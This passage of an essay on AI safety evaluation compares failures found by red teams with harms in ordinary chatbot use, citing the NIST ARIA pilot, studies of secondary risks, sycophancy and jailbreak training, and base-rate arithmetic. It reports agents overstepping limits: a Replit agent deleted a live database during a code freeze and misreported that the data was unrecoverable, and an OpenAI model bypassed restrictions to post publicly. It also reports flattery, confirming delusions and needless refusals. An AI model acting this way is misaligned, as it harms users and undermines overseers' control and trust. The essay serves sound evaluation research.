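Unlike these studies, a NIST pilot in autumn 2024 tested the same systems with both ordinary users and attackers. The pilot was part of NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). All were text chatbots built on language models. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) required every application to go through scripted tests (which NIST calls "model testing"), red teaming and field testing.

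Participants in the largest American public exercise attacked three scenarios, each of which NIST chose as a harmless stand-in for a serious risk. TV Spoilers had to keep plots secret, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner had to respect each person's diet, which represented serving different groups equally well. Pathfinder, the travel adviser, had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. NIST called these limits *guardrails*, and an application could violate its guardrail either by releasing prohibited information or by being overcautious and withholding permitted information.

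NIST wrote 16 prompts for the scripted tests. In the Meal Planner script, the user asked for 4 July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for eight people, for under $50 and for somebody with coeliac disease. In the Pathfinder script, the user asked how to get to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, and then how the answer would change if someone in the group used a wheelchair.

The red teamers came from the public exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe. NIST (2025) reproduces their instructions, which told them to "break" the guardrails and explained what each scenario stood for. After each scenario they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. In the questionnaire, they could also report anything harmful that had come up outside the scenario, including harms that NIST had not listed.

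The plan was to recruit federal government volunteers as field testers. Each began with a "free play" conversation about any topic they liked, then used the applications for their evident purpose until they had the information they needed. They rated how helpful, accurate and complete the answers were. They also reported whether they had received spoilers, unsuitable food suggestions or false travel information, and whether they would actually cook the meal or take the trip. Under the plan, testers did not know which application they were using.

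Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. When asked whether a guardrail had been violated, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They couldn't tell in 111 cases and skipped the question in another 223 because of an earlier answer. NIST also reports a smaller, "calibrated" set of answers, with 49 yes and 218 no. Violations made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers in the full set and 18% in the calibrated set. Both figures combine the three kinds of testing, so neither shows how often ordinary users met a violation.

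### What each kind of testing found

NIST converted the annotations and questionnaires to scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published examples for three pairs of application and scenario. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), each score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the annotators' and testers' assessments, while scores for the scripted tests come from annotators alone. The data came from 196 sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

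| Score | Pathfinder, application A | TV Spoilers, application B | Meal Planner, application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, scripted tests | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall, red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Guardrail violations, scripted tests | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrail violations, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

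Each kind of testing gave a different application its worst overall score. The travel application scored perfectly on scripted tests of basic functionality, response quality and up-to-date information, but annotators found problems with all three both when people used it normally and when they attacked it.

The television application did worst with ordinary users. Field testers rated it in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and rated the other two applications much better on helpfulness and satisfaction. Their answers about whether it had revealed spoilers gave it the best possible score, 0.0, but annotators who read the field dialogues gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. The users may have missed spoilers, or the application may have withheld permitted information, which also counted as a violation. Withholding information would fit the users' complaint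 that its answers were incomplete.

The meal planner did very badly on the scripts but fairly well with people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the application handled single scripted prompts poorly, or the scripts didn't resemble the way people plan meals. The last prompt in the script is a question about whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese. If the application received that prompt by itself, it could hardly have answered sensibly.

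The guardrail scores provide the pilot's closest comparison between attackers and ordinary users, because annotators answered the same question about both. The score was higher under attack for all three applications, but for the travel application the difference was small (3.87 against 3.42). People who wanted to plan a trip apparently ran into false information nearly as readily as people who were trying to provoke it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the scores have no margins of error and the three applications had only 19 field testers between them.

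The overall scores are even less suitable for such a comparison. The annotators assessed the style and flow of a conversation only in red teaming and field testing, and the two groups of testers filled in different questionnaires. After testing ended, NIST decided which questions would count towards the score. It also seems odd that all three applications, which did different tasks, scored 4.69 for superfluous or irrelevant information in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The annotators made only 65 annotations of content in the whole pilot, so these scores are probably weak evidence about any single application.

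NIST warns against comparing the three columns, because each combines a different application with a different task. The red teamers also may not have attacked all seven applications, since Kennedy and colleagues mention only three language models. The pilot was mainly a trial of the method, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Missing people and old models

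The people most likely to suffer serious harm seldom take part in controlled studies. The medical trial and the ARIA red teaming admitted only adults. An ethics committee would not normally let researchers give a chatbot to suicidal teenagers to see whether it made them worse, or keep somebody in a study while they became delusional. These protections are necessary, but they mean that a trial that finds no serious harm is weak evidence about people like those in the incident databases whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt themselves. Criminals don't volunteer for uplift studies either, and a paid novice may give up on a frustrating task sooner than somebody with a grievance and plenty of time.

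Studies with people are also slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. NIST's report appeared about a year after its testing. By then the developers had released much better models, so findings about the old ones may no longer hold. A newer model may explain itself more clearly to patients, but it may also give more useful help to a novice in a laboratory.

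Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to forecast the uplift from new models. Researchers would fit a formula of the form

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

to the results for older models, where each β shows how much a change in a benchmark score changes the uplift. They could then put in a new model's benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain, and run another trial with people only as a spot check or when the forecast looked worrying. This would save a lot of time if benchmarks predicted what people can do with a model. In the medical trial, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so at least for ordinary users the forecast might go badly wrong.

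## Whether the failures differ in kind

Work against attackers should also protect ordinary users if the failures attackers find mostly have the same causes as those found in ordinary use. But if failures in ordinary use have causes of their own, a developer could make a model very hard to jailbreak without making it any safer for ordinary users.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, argue for a separate class of failures they call *secondary risks*, in which the prompt is benign and the model completes the task, but the response is still harmful.

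In one hypothetical example, a user asks, "How do I clean up my disk?" The reply correctly explains how to remove temporary files but adds a command that also deletes the user's documents. The user only wanted more space, but anybody who ran every command would lose their work. The table compares this with an invented jailbreak and an invented hallucination on the same subject.

| Condition | Secondary risk | Jailbreak | Hallucination |
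|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt? | Yes | No. The user wants to wipe a colleague's computer and defeats a safeguard to get help | Yes |
| Task completed? | Yes | Yes. The user gets a working command | No. The reply describes a clean-up button that doesn't exist |
| Harmful response? | Yes. It deletes documents that the user wanted to keep | Yes. The harm is what the user asked for | Perhaps not. The user looks for the button and gives up |

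A real reply can fit more than one category. One example Chen and colleagues give of secondary risks is a GPT-4o reply that completed its task but also added invented material, which makes it a hallucination too.

Requiring a completed task also leaves out many failures that hurt people in ordinary use. If somebody asks for the right dose of a medicine and gets the wrong one, the model hasn't completed the task, so the error doesn't count as a secondary risk, however ill the person becomes. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases because they think a failure to do what the user asked mostly reflects a lack of ability, which they treat as a separate problem from safety.

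Harms found by ordinary users have been divided into two patterns. In an *excessive response*, the model answers the question and adds something risky. In *speculative advice*, it guesses at something the user never said and acts on the guess. When a user asked one AI agent to find a pair of Apple AirPods, it ordered them without confirmation. Another user asked how to make a million dollars quickly, and the agent tried to borrow money from wealthy people on social media in the user's name.

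### Why a model would add something harmful

Chen and colleagues blame a combination of three things. The user's intention is often unclear, so the model has to guess. Training rewards replies that seem helpful, and longer replies often seem more helpful. And the part of training that discourages unsafe replies doesn't penalise the harmful addition, because it looks like more help.

A standard formula for this kind of training shows how these could work together. After training, the probability of a reply is proportional to

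probability before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β controls how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose the disk reply with the dangerous command is at first half as likely as the plain reply. It seems more thorough, so its reward is 0.1 higher, and β is also 0.1. Its relative probability then grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which makes it 1.4 times as likely as the plain reply. If a safety signal took 0.5 off the reward for the dangerous command, the reply would end up less than a hundredth as likely as the plain one. (All these numbers are made up.)

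Chen and colleagues argue that secondary risks keep a non-zero probability under the objectives used in training. This is a weak claim by itself, because the same is true of any reply the model could have written before that training, including instructions for building a bomb. Secondary risks could be a separate class if training doesn't penalize them, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect. Earlier research found that training tends to reward length, but secondary risks persisted when Chen and colleagues limited the length of replies, so long-windedness can't be the whole explanation. A missing penalty is consistent with the finding that most moderation systems failed to flag polite errors by real chatbots.

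### The 18% and the 68%

To measure how common these failures are across models, Chen and colleagues wrote an automated search. It rewords a prompt, scores the model's answers and keeps the rewordings that produce the riskiest answers, using about 30 queries for each new prompt. GPT-4o gave excessive responses to 67.5% of the prompts after this search, against 18.1% under a baseline labelled "random". Its figures for speculative advice were 62.1% and 15.8%. Claude 3.7 did best of the nine text models, with 58.4% and 13.2% for excessive responses, and Gemma 2 27B did worst, with 75.8% and 25.5%. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

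The 18.1% baseline measures how often GPT-4o fails on questions chosen because they invite this kind of failure, not how often it fails in ordinary use. "Random" refers to random sampling, which Chen and colleagues list among common search methods. They applied it to 650 prompts that a language model had written from templates and examples, with instructions to keep the user's aim innocent while making a risky answer possible. Ordinary use includes many requests for recipes, translations and help with emails, where the rate could be far lower.

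The program that scored the answers may also have affected the results. Its instructions described the input as "potentially malicious or adversarial", which could have made it more likely to find something wrong. Human reviewers checked some of the results for prompts with images and put GPT-4o's rate of excessive responses at 13.7% under the baseline and 52.9% after the search. The program's figures were 16.6% and 57.3%, so it was somewhat too severe, but the gap between the two conditions was real.

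A prompt found by such a search can still be benign. People who compared the reworded prompts with the originals agreed more than 90% of the time that the meaning had stayed the same. Rewordings that the search found on GPT-4o also worked on five other models 40% to 46% of the time, so they don't just exploit a quirk of one model. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so somebody will probably type something similar.

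But benign prompts may not be representative. The search gave a weight of 1 to the riskiness of the answer, 0.2 to completing the task and 0.1 to avoiding suspicion, and it kept the innocent phrasings that produced risky answers. The results show that such failures exist and that a determined tester can find them easily. Red teams show roughly the same thing about jailbreaks.

Starting from real messages helps only partly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for casual messages to which ChatGPT had given a socially harmful reply, for example by flattering the user, going along with a false claim or presenting itself as a replacement for human company. They had 322 messages after removing duplicates, and used language models to rewrite near misses into another 647. Seven people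 tried to tell these rewrites from real messages and picked the real one only 29% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The messages are lifelike, but Huang and colleagues selected all of them because some model had failed on them.

### Failures that attackers seldom look for

An attacker gains nothing when a chatbot flatters them or agrees with their false beliefs, so tests built around forbidden content rarely cover these failures, although either can seriously harm a vulnerable person. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who, after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. The model might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by asking interested questions.

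Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on their 969 messages and checked each reply against the rules it was likely to break. The best model, Grok 4.7, broke 13.8% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.6%, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen broke around 60%. Across the models, the most common violations were failing to say they were AIs when the user seemed to think otherwise (63%), standing in for human relationships (63%) and flattery (54%). Letting a model reason longer before answering didn't help.

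Breaking a rule isn't necessarily harmful. One rule forbids a chatbot to say "we" in a way that implies it is human, and many people would find that trivial. But the results suggest that more capable models can behave worse socially, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks but broke more of the rules. They also suggest that developers can reduce these failures fairly quickly, since the first Grok model in the study, from 19 months earlier, broke 67.3% of the rules, the worst result of all.

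### Long conversations

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when somebody first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

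A longer conversation is more likely to contain an unsafe reply even if the safeguards never weaken, because each reply is another chance for one, just as extra attempts raise an attack success rate. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers have to measure whether a later reply is more likely to be unsafe than an earlier one.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) scored the model's replies throughout each conversation while a simulated user kept pursuing the same harmful aim. The share of safe replies fell as the conversations went on, sometimes even when the user applied no more pressure than before and the user's own messages had become less harmful. The paper attributes the decline to persistence and not simply to the number of turns.

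This evidence comes from attacks, but ordinary users can be persistent too. A person in despair may return to the same subject every night for weeks without wanting to defeat a safeguard. If persistence itself weakens the safeguards, it probably does so whatever the person's reasons.

Huang and colleagues also found higher violation rates in 229 real conversations of two to five turns than in opening messages. They picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one wasn't, which may account for some of the increase.

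In a later update, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's replies now fell short of the company's mental health guidelines 65% to 80% less often. The Decoder, a news site, reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in tests of longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI makes these tests deliberately hard and warns that their error rates don't represent average use. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time, so OpenAI evidently didn't consider the problem solved.

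### Needless refusals and misread answers

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most attack tests and be useless. If a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and the chatbot refuses to discuss toxic gas, the parent still doesn't know which products to keep apart, but a red team looking for forbidden content has nothing to report.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) show in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* how strengthening a model against attack can produce this failure. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered when they were placed inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak version as it had to the direct request. On one set of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

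The trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless questions that looked harmful. A gentler method had almost no effect on needless refusals, with 88.3% of these questions answered, but it stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Its average attack success rate was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for the trained model. The figures for harmless questions come from only 191 prompts, none typical of what users ask. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless questions to the training would fix most of the problem, but they didn't test this.

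Developers have also looked for options between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are as helpful as possible within safety limits. For instance, the model can give a general answer that leaves out dangerous details. This might help the parent with the cleaning products, who needs a warning but not the chemistry.

Other failures appear only when a person reads the answer, as in the medical trial. The bromide poisoning may be a similar case. If the man misread a sound answer, the response wasn't harmful, so the case doesn't meet the definition of a secondary risk. But one cause Chen and colleagues propose fits it well. A question about replacing chloride could be about cleaning or food, and a model that answers without clarifying which is meant will sometimes answer the wrong question.

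### A shared weakness

One argument against a sharp division is that ordinary-looking conversation can easily produce forbidden content. *Speak Easy* (2025) tested simple, non-technical ways of talking to a model that are common in everyday use, and found that they raised the attack success rate by an average of 31.9 percentage points. Because a harmful answer matters less if nobody can follow it, the researchers also scored answers from 0 to 1 on whether they offered clear steps and useful details. That score rose by an average of 0.426.

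A technically unskilled user isn't necessarily an ordinary one, though. *Speak Easy* is about people who want something harmful and get it without special knowledge. Its results therefore show that an attack need not look like an attack, but not that people with innocent aims receive dangerous instructions.

A stronger argument is that the same weakness could cause both the failures ordinary users find and those attackers find. Irpan and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model and a jailbroken one both answer a plain question well but answer badly when the prompt includes something irrelevant. For example, a sycophantic model may know that 2 + 2 is 4 but choose 5 when the user says they like 5. In a jailbreak, the irrelevant material is the text around a forbidden request.

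To test this, the researchers used the same two training methods against both sycophancy and jailbreaks. One trains the model to give the same reply with and without the irrelevant material. The other trains it to produce the same *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, but matching replies worked much better against jailbreaks.

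This is better evidence that the two failures are similar than that they have a single cause. Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks with separate sets of examples, so the results don't show whether a model trained to resist flattery also becomes harder to jailbreak. Testing that would be the most direct way to check for a shared cause. And if the two failures worked the same way inside the model, it would be a little surprising for one method to do as well as the other on sycophancy but so much worse on jailbreaks.

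### Agents that do damage by themselves

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although nobody had attacked the system. The deletion happened during a "code freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, according to Fortune (2025), but he recovered it manually.

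An agent might lose a user's data by accident, or it might delete a company's files because a stranger's email to an office worker contained a prompt injection. In both cases, the user asked for something normal and the agent used access it legitimately had. The main difference is that the stranger chose the target and can adapt to the defences, sending another message if the first one fails.

Some measures help in both cases. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Each of these would also limit what an injected instruction could do. Other measures help in only one case. A filter for hostile emails would not have helped Lemkin, for example, and clearer instructions from the user won't stop an attack that arrives by email.

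Accidents also have various causes. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent running on Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, points to a technical mistake. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so deleting the wrong thing in one folder can empty a different one. With a mistake like this, the agent may have understood what the user wanted.

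*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out mistakes of this kind, because better models will probably make fewer of them, and also leaves out prompt injection. It covers cases where an agent misunderstands a benign request and then deliberately does something unsafe. In one, a user wanted to set up an account with limited privileges, and the agent weakened the login rules for the whole computer.

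The researchers began with ordinary computer tasks in which the agents had done no harm in five runs. Language models then reworded the instructions up to ten times, keeping them benign and realistic. For operating system tasks, 72.5% of the starting points eventually led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful. Vague requests were a recurring cause. For example, an agent asked to clean up deleted too much.

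Five clean runs are a fairly weak baseline. Even if the wording made no difference, a task that goes wrong one time in ten would have a 59% chance of passing all five, and then a 65% chance of going wrong at least once in ten more. The wording probably did matter, because the successful instructions also caused harm in 35% to 54% of cases when Jones and colleagues tried them three times each on other agents. But the design doesn't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of trying again. The automatic judge also overcounted successes. In the 30 most severe operating-system cases, it marked 93.3% as successes against Claude 4.5 Opus, while human reviewers confirmed 56.7%.

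*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between accidents and attacks by third parties. All 300 of its tasks begin with a benign instruction. In 159, the danger is already on the screen, mostly as a trap such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, carrying out the instruction causes the harm, for instance because the document the user wants to forward contains confidential passwords.

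Claude 4.5 Opus did something harmful in 54.7% of the tasks in the first group and 40.4% in the second. Traps were more dangerous, but not by much, and the tasks in the two groups differ in other ways. Both figures count a task as harmful if the agent did harm in any of three runs, so the average rate for a single run could be as low as a third of each. Two experts also designed every task around a hidden danger, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the agent would do harm on a normal working day.

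Ding and colleagues then rewrote the benign instructions to ask openly for the harm. The agents caused much less of it, because they recognised the requests and refused. Agents that refused usually did so in their first few steps and seldom reconsidered later. These safeguards seem to depend mainly on the request and too little on what happens while the agent carries it out.

Agents that work for many hours bring further problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company used internally on research tasks. The model had instructions to post its results only in the company's chat system. Instead, it got round restrictions that should have stopped it and posted them on a public project's site, as the project's instructions for contributors required. OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour, and the company paused access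 to the model. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training it to remember them improved its behaviour.

### Different mechanisms and different routes

OpenAI's agent made the same basic error as an agent that falls for a prompt injection, because it followed instructions in material it was reading over those of the person it was working for. The project's organisers had meant no harm, so the failure came about differently, but the mechanism looks much the same. Safeguards probably also weaken in a similar way when ordinary users and attackers persist, although most of the detailed evidence comes from attacks.

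Jailbreaks, secondary risks and needless refusals may also share a cause, if safeguards respond mostly to how a request looks. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look acceptable. A request to tidy up some files raises no suspicion, so nothing prompts the model to check what it is about to delete. A harmless question about mixing cleaning products looks dangerous, so the model may refuse it. This would explain why the model that Irpan and colleagues trained to resist jailbreaks also refused more harmless questions. The explanation is an inference from how models behave, since none of these studies traced all three failures inside one model.

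Flattery and agreement with false beliefs differ more from jailbreaks in mechanism. A jailbreak gets past safeguards that training put in place, whereas training can reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed, so stronger refusals won't fix it. If the reported cause is right, the deletion of 48,000 files was a third kind of failure, caused by a lack of technical skill. An attacker could still exploit either the tendency to flatter or the lack of skill.

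When people misread a sound answer, the failure comes partly from outside the model, from what they know and how they apply it. Attackers can misread answers too, so this failure isn't limited to ordinary use.

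## How often each kind of failure occurs

How developers should divide their limited time between attacks and ordinary use depends partly on how common each kind of failure is. Red teams report how often attacks succeed, and conversation logs can show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Comparing the two also requires knowing what share of real use consists of attacks, which is presumably small.

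### A model of daily failures

The expected number of failures in a day is

daily failures = V[(1 − s)p + s·a]

where V is the number of messages, s is the share of them that are attacks, p is the chance that an ordinary message leads to a failure, and a is the attack success rate. V(1 − s)p is the number of failures in ordinary use, and V·s·a is the number that attackers cause.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives a billion messages a day, of which a million (0.1%) are attacks. It fails on 2% of the attacks and on 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary messages, so attacks cause 20,000 failures a day and ordinary messages cause about 10,000. An attack is 2,000 times as likely as an ordinary message to cause a failure, but attacks cause only about twice as many failures in total.

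The two sources are equal when s·a = (1 − s)p, which gives

s = p ÷ (a + p) = 0.00001 ÷ 0.02001 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05% of messages. If attacks are rarer than that, ordinary use produces more failures. The break-even share changes a lot with p and a:

| Failure rate in ordinary use | Break-even share of attacks if 2% succeed | Break-even share of attacks if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
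| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

Since s is a share of messages, a must also be a success rate per message, which was 3.4% in the AISI and Gray Swan contest. Using the near-100% rate from the later paper would overstate failures from attacks by a factor of about 29.

The formula also works for only one kind of failure at a time. Almost all harmful flattery, for example, comes from ordinary use, whatever the overall share of attacks. Few ordinary users ask how to make anthrax, so p is probably close to zero for weapons recipes. A total across all failures would mostly reflect the most common kind, which could well be trivial.

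### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

Companies with access to conversations can look for p directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of distress were among ChatGPT users in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
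| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000. The three groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together. In the row on suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

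It is hard to estimate a yearly share from a weekly one. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If they were different people every week and the total number of users stayed the same, it would be 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%.

To classify conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, and had outside mental health experts review them. OpenAI warns that conversations showing these signs are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. Any system that catches a useful share of the real cases also flags some false ones.

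Suppose that 100 messages in a million really show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It flags about 1,090 messages, of which roughly 1,000 are mistakes. A plain count of flagged messages would then be nearly 11 times too high, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of all messages. (The numbers are made up and don't describe OpenAI's detector.)

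Even a perfect detector would measure distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone may have been suicidal for months before opening the chatbot, and may get a sensible reply that encourages them to call a crisis line. As OpenAI points out, mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a service with very many users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT couldn't exist without it, but attachment alone doesn't show that the person is worse off.

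A failure needs both a user in distress and a reply that falls short:

rate of failures = share of messages that show distress × share of replies to them that fall short

OpenAI doesn't report what share of ChatGPT's replies in suicide-related conversations are unsatisfactory in real use. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced that share by 65%, but this could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

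The updated model also gave satisfactory replies in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI makes these tests deliberately hard, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 0.05%, which gives 45 bad replies about suicide per million messages, probably overstates the true figure. Nobody can calculate that figure from what OpenAI has published there.

Judging the replies is also difficult. Mental health professionals who assessed whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

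### Conversations that could mislead the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They examined what the chatbot did as well as the state of the user. They looked for conversations that might lead the user to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

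A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results describe almost only ordinary use. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected has mild potential to distort the user's beliefs, while confirming a delusion about a government plot has severe potential.

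About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often through flattering agreement with what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting the user. Severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Around 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

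Sharma and colleagues use the relationship between doctor and patient to explain why the potential for harm isn't the same as harm. A doctor controls access to medicines and explains the illness, so they could easily mislead a patient, but a good doctor uses that position to help. A chatbot that writes someone's messages to a partner has similar potential for harm, but the messages may say exactly what the person wanted to say.

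The researchers therefore also looked for evidence that something had gone wrong, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no cases of distorted moral judgement.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figures could also be too high. In the most common pattern, users sought out distorted beliefs and built on them, and some may have been just as convinced before they started. The logs have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same people would have believed without Claude.

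The ratings themselves contain errors. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that standard and still rate many moderate cases as severe. Because only 0.076% of conversations are in the severe category, a small number of such mistakes would noticeably change the rate. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

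An average rate can also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with around 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate than Claude even if it gave identical replies, so these percentages may not apply to other products.

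Sharma and colleagues calculate that if these rates applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs. By the same calculation, users would show signs of distorted beliefs in about 48,000 conversations a day.

The researchers also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in how much people trusted them or in who chose to leave ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that complaints would greatly understate how common they are.

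### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Factual errors can be much more common than this, at least on difficult subjects. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports tests of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked popular election questions exactly as Google's autocomplete worded them.

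In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On those questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website.

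The percentage depends heavily on what researchers ask and what they count. Across all the election questions in the October sample, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. This is a broader standard, because an answer can be incomplete without containing anything false.

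Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Reports from the same year could put the failure rate on election questions at 5%, 14%, 36% or 90%, depending on the questions, the chatbots and the definition of failure.

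These figures apply only to questions about elections, which most people aren't asking. To get a base rate for all messages, researchers would have to multiply the error rate by the share of messages that ask such questions. If, hypothetically, one message in 10,000 asked how to vote, a billion messages would include 100,000 such questions, and 5.9% of the answers, or 5,900, could mislead a voter. The share of messages asking how to vote would be far lower on most days than in the week before an election.

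The October average is also a share of answers rather than of users. If most voters used one of the more accurate services, 5.9% would be too high an estimate of the share of voters misled. And people might phrase a question differently to a chatbot than to Google, with more detail about where they live. Still, an ordinary voter could easily ask any of the prompts, so this is better evidence about ordinary use than a test built from deliberately difficult questions.

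Some failures are also non-answers. When the researchers asked the same four questions in English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones. A count of false statements would leave these out, but a voter who gets no answer may also miss a deadline.

### What a clean test shows

A test may find no examples of rarer failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how reassuring that result should be.

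Suppose a model produces no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, its chance of getting through one prompt safely is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through all 520 is

(1 − p)⁵²⁰

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

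The test shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit. A model at that limit would fail about 5.7 million times on a billion similar prompts.

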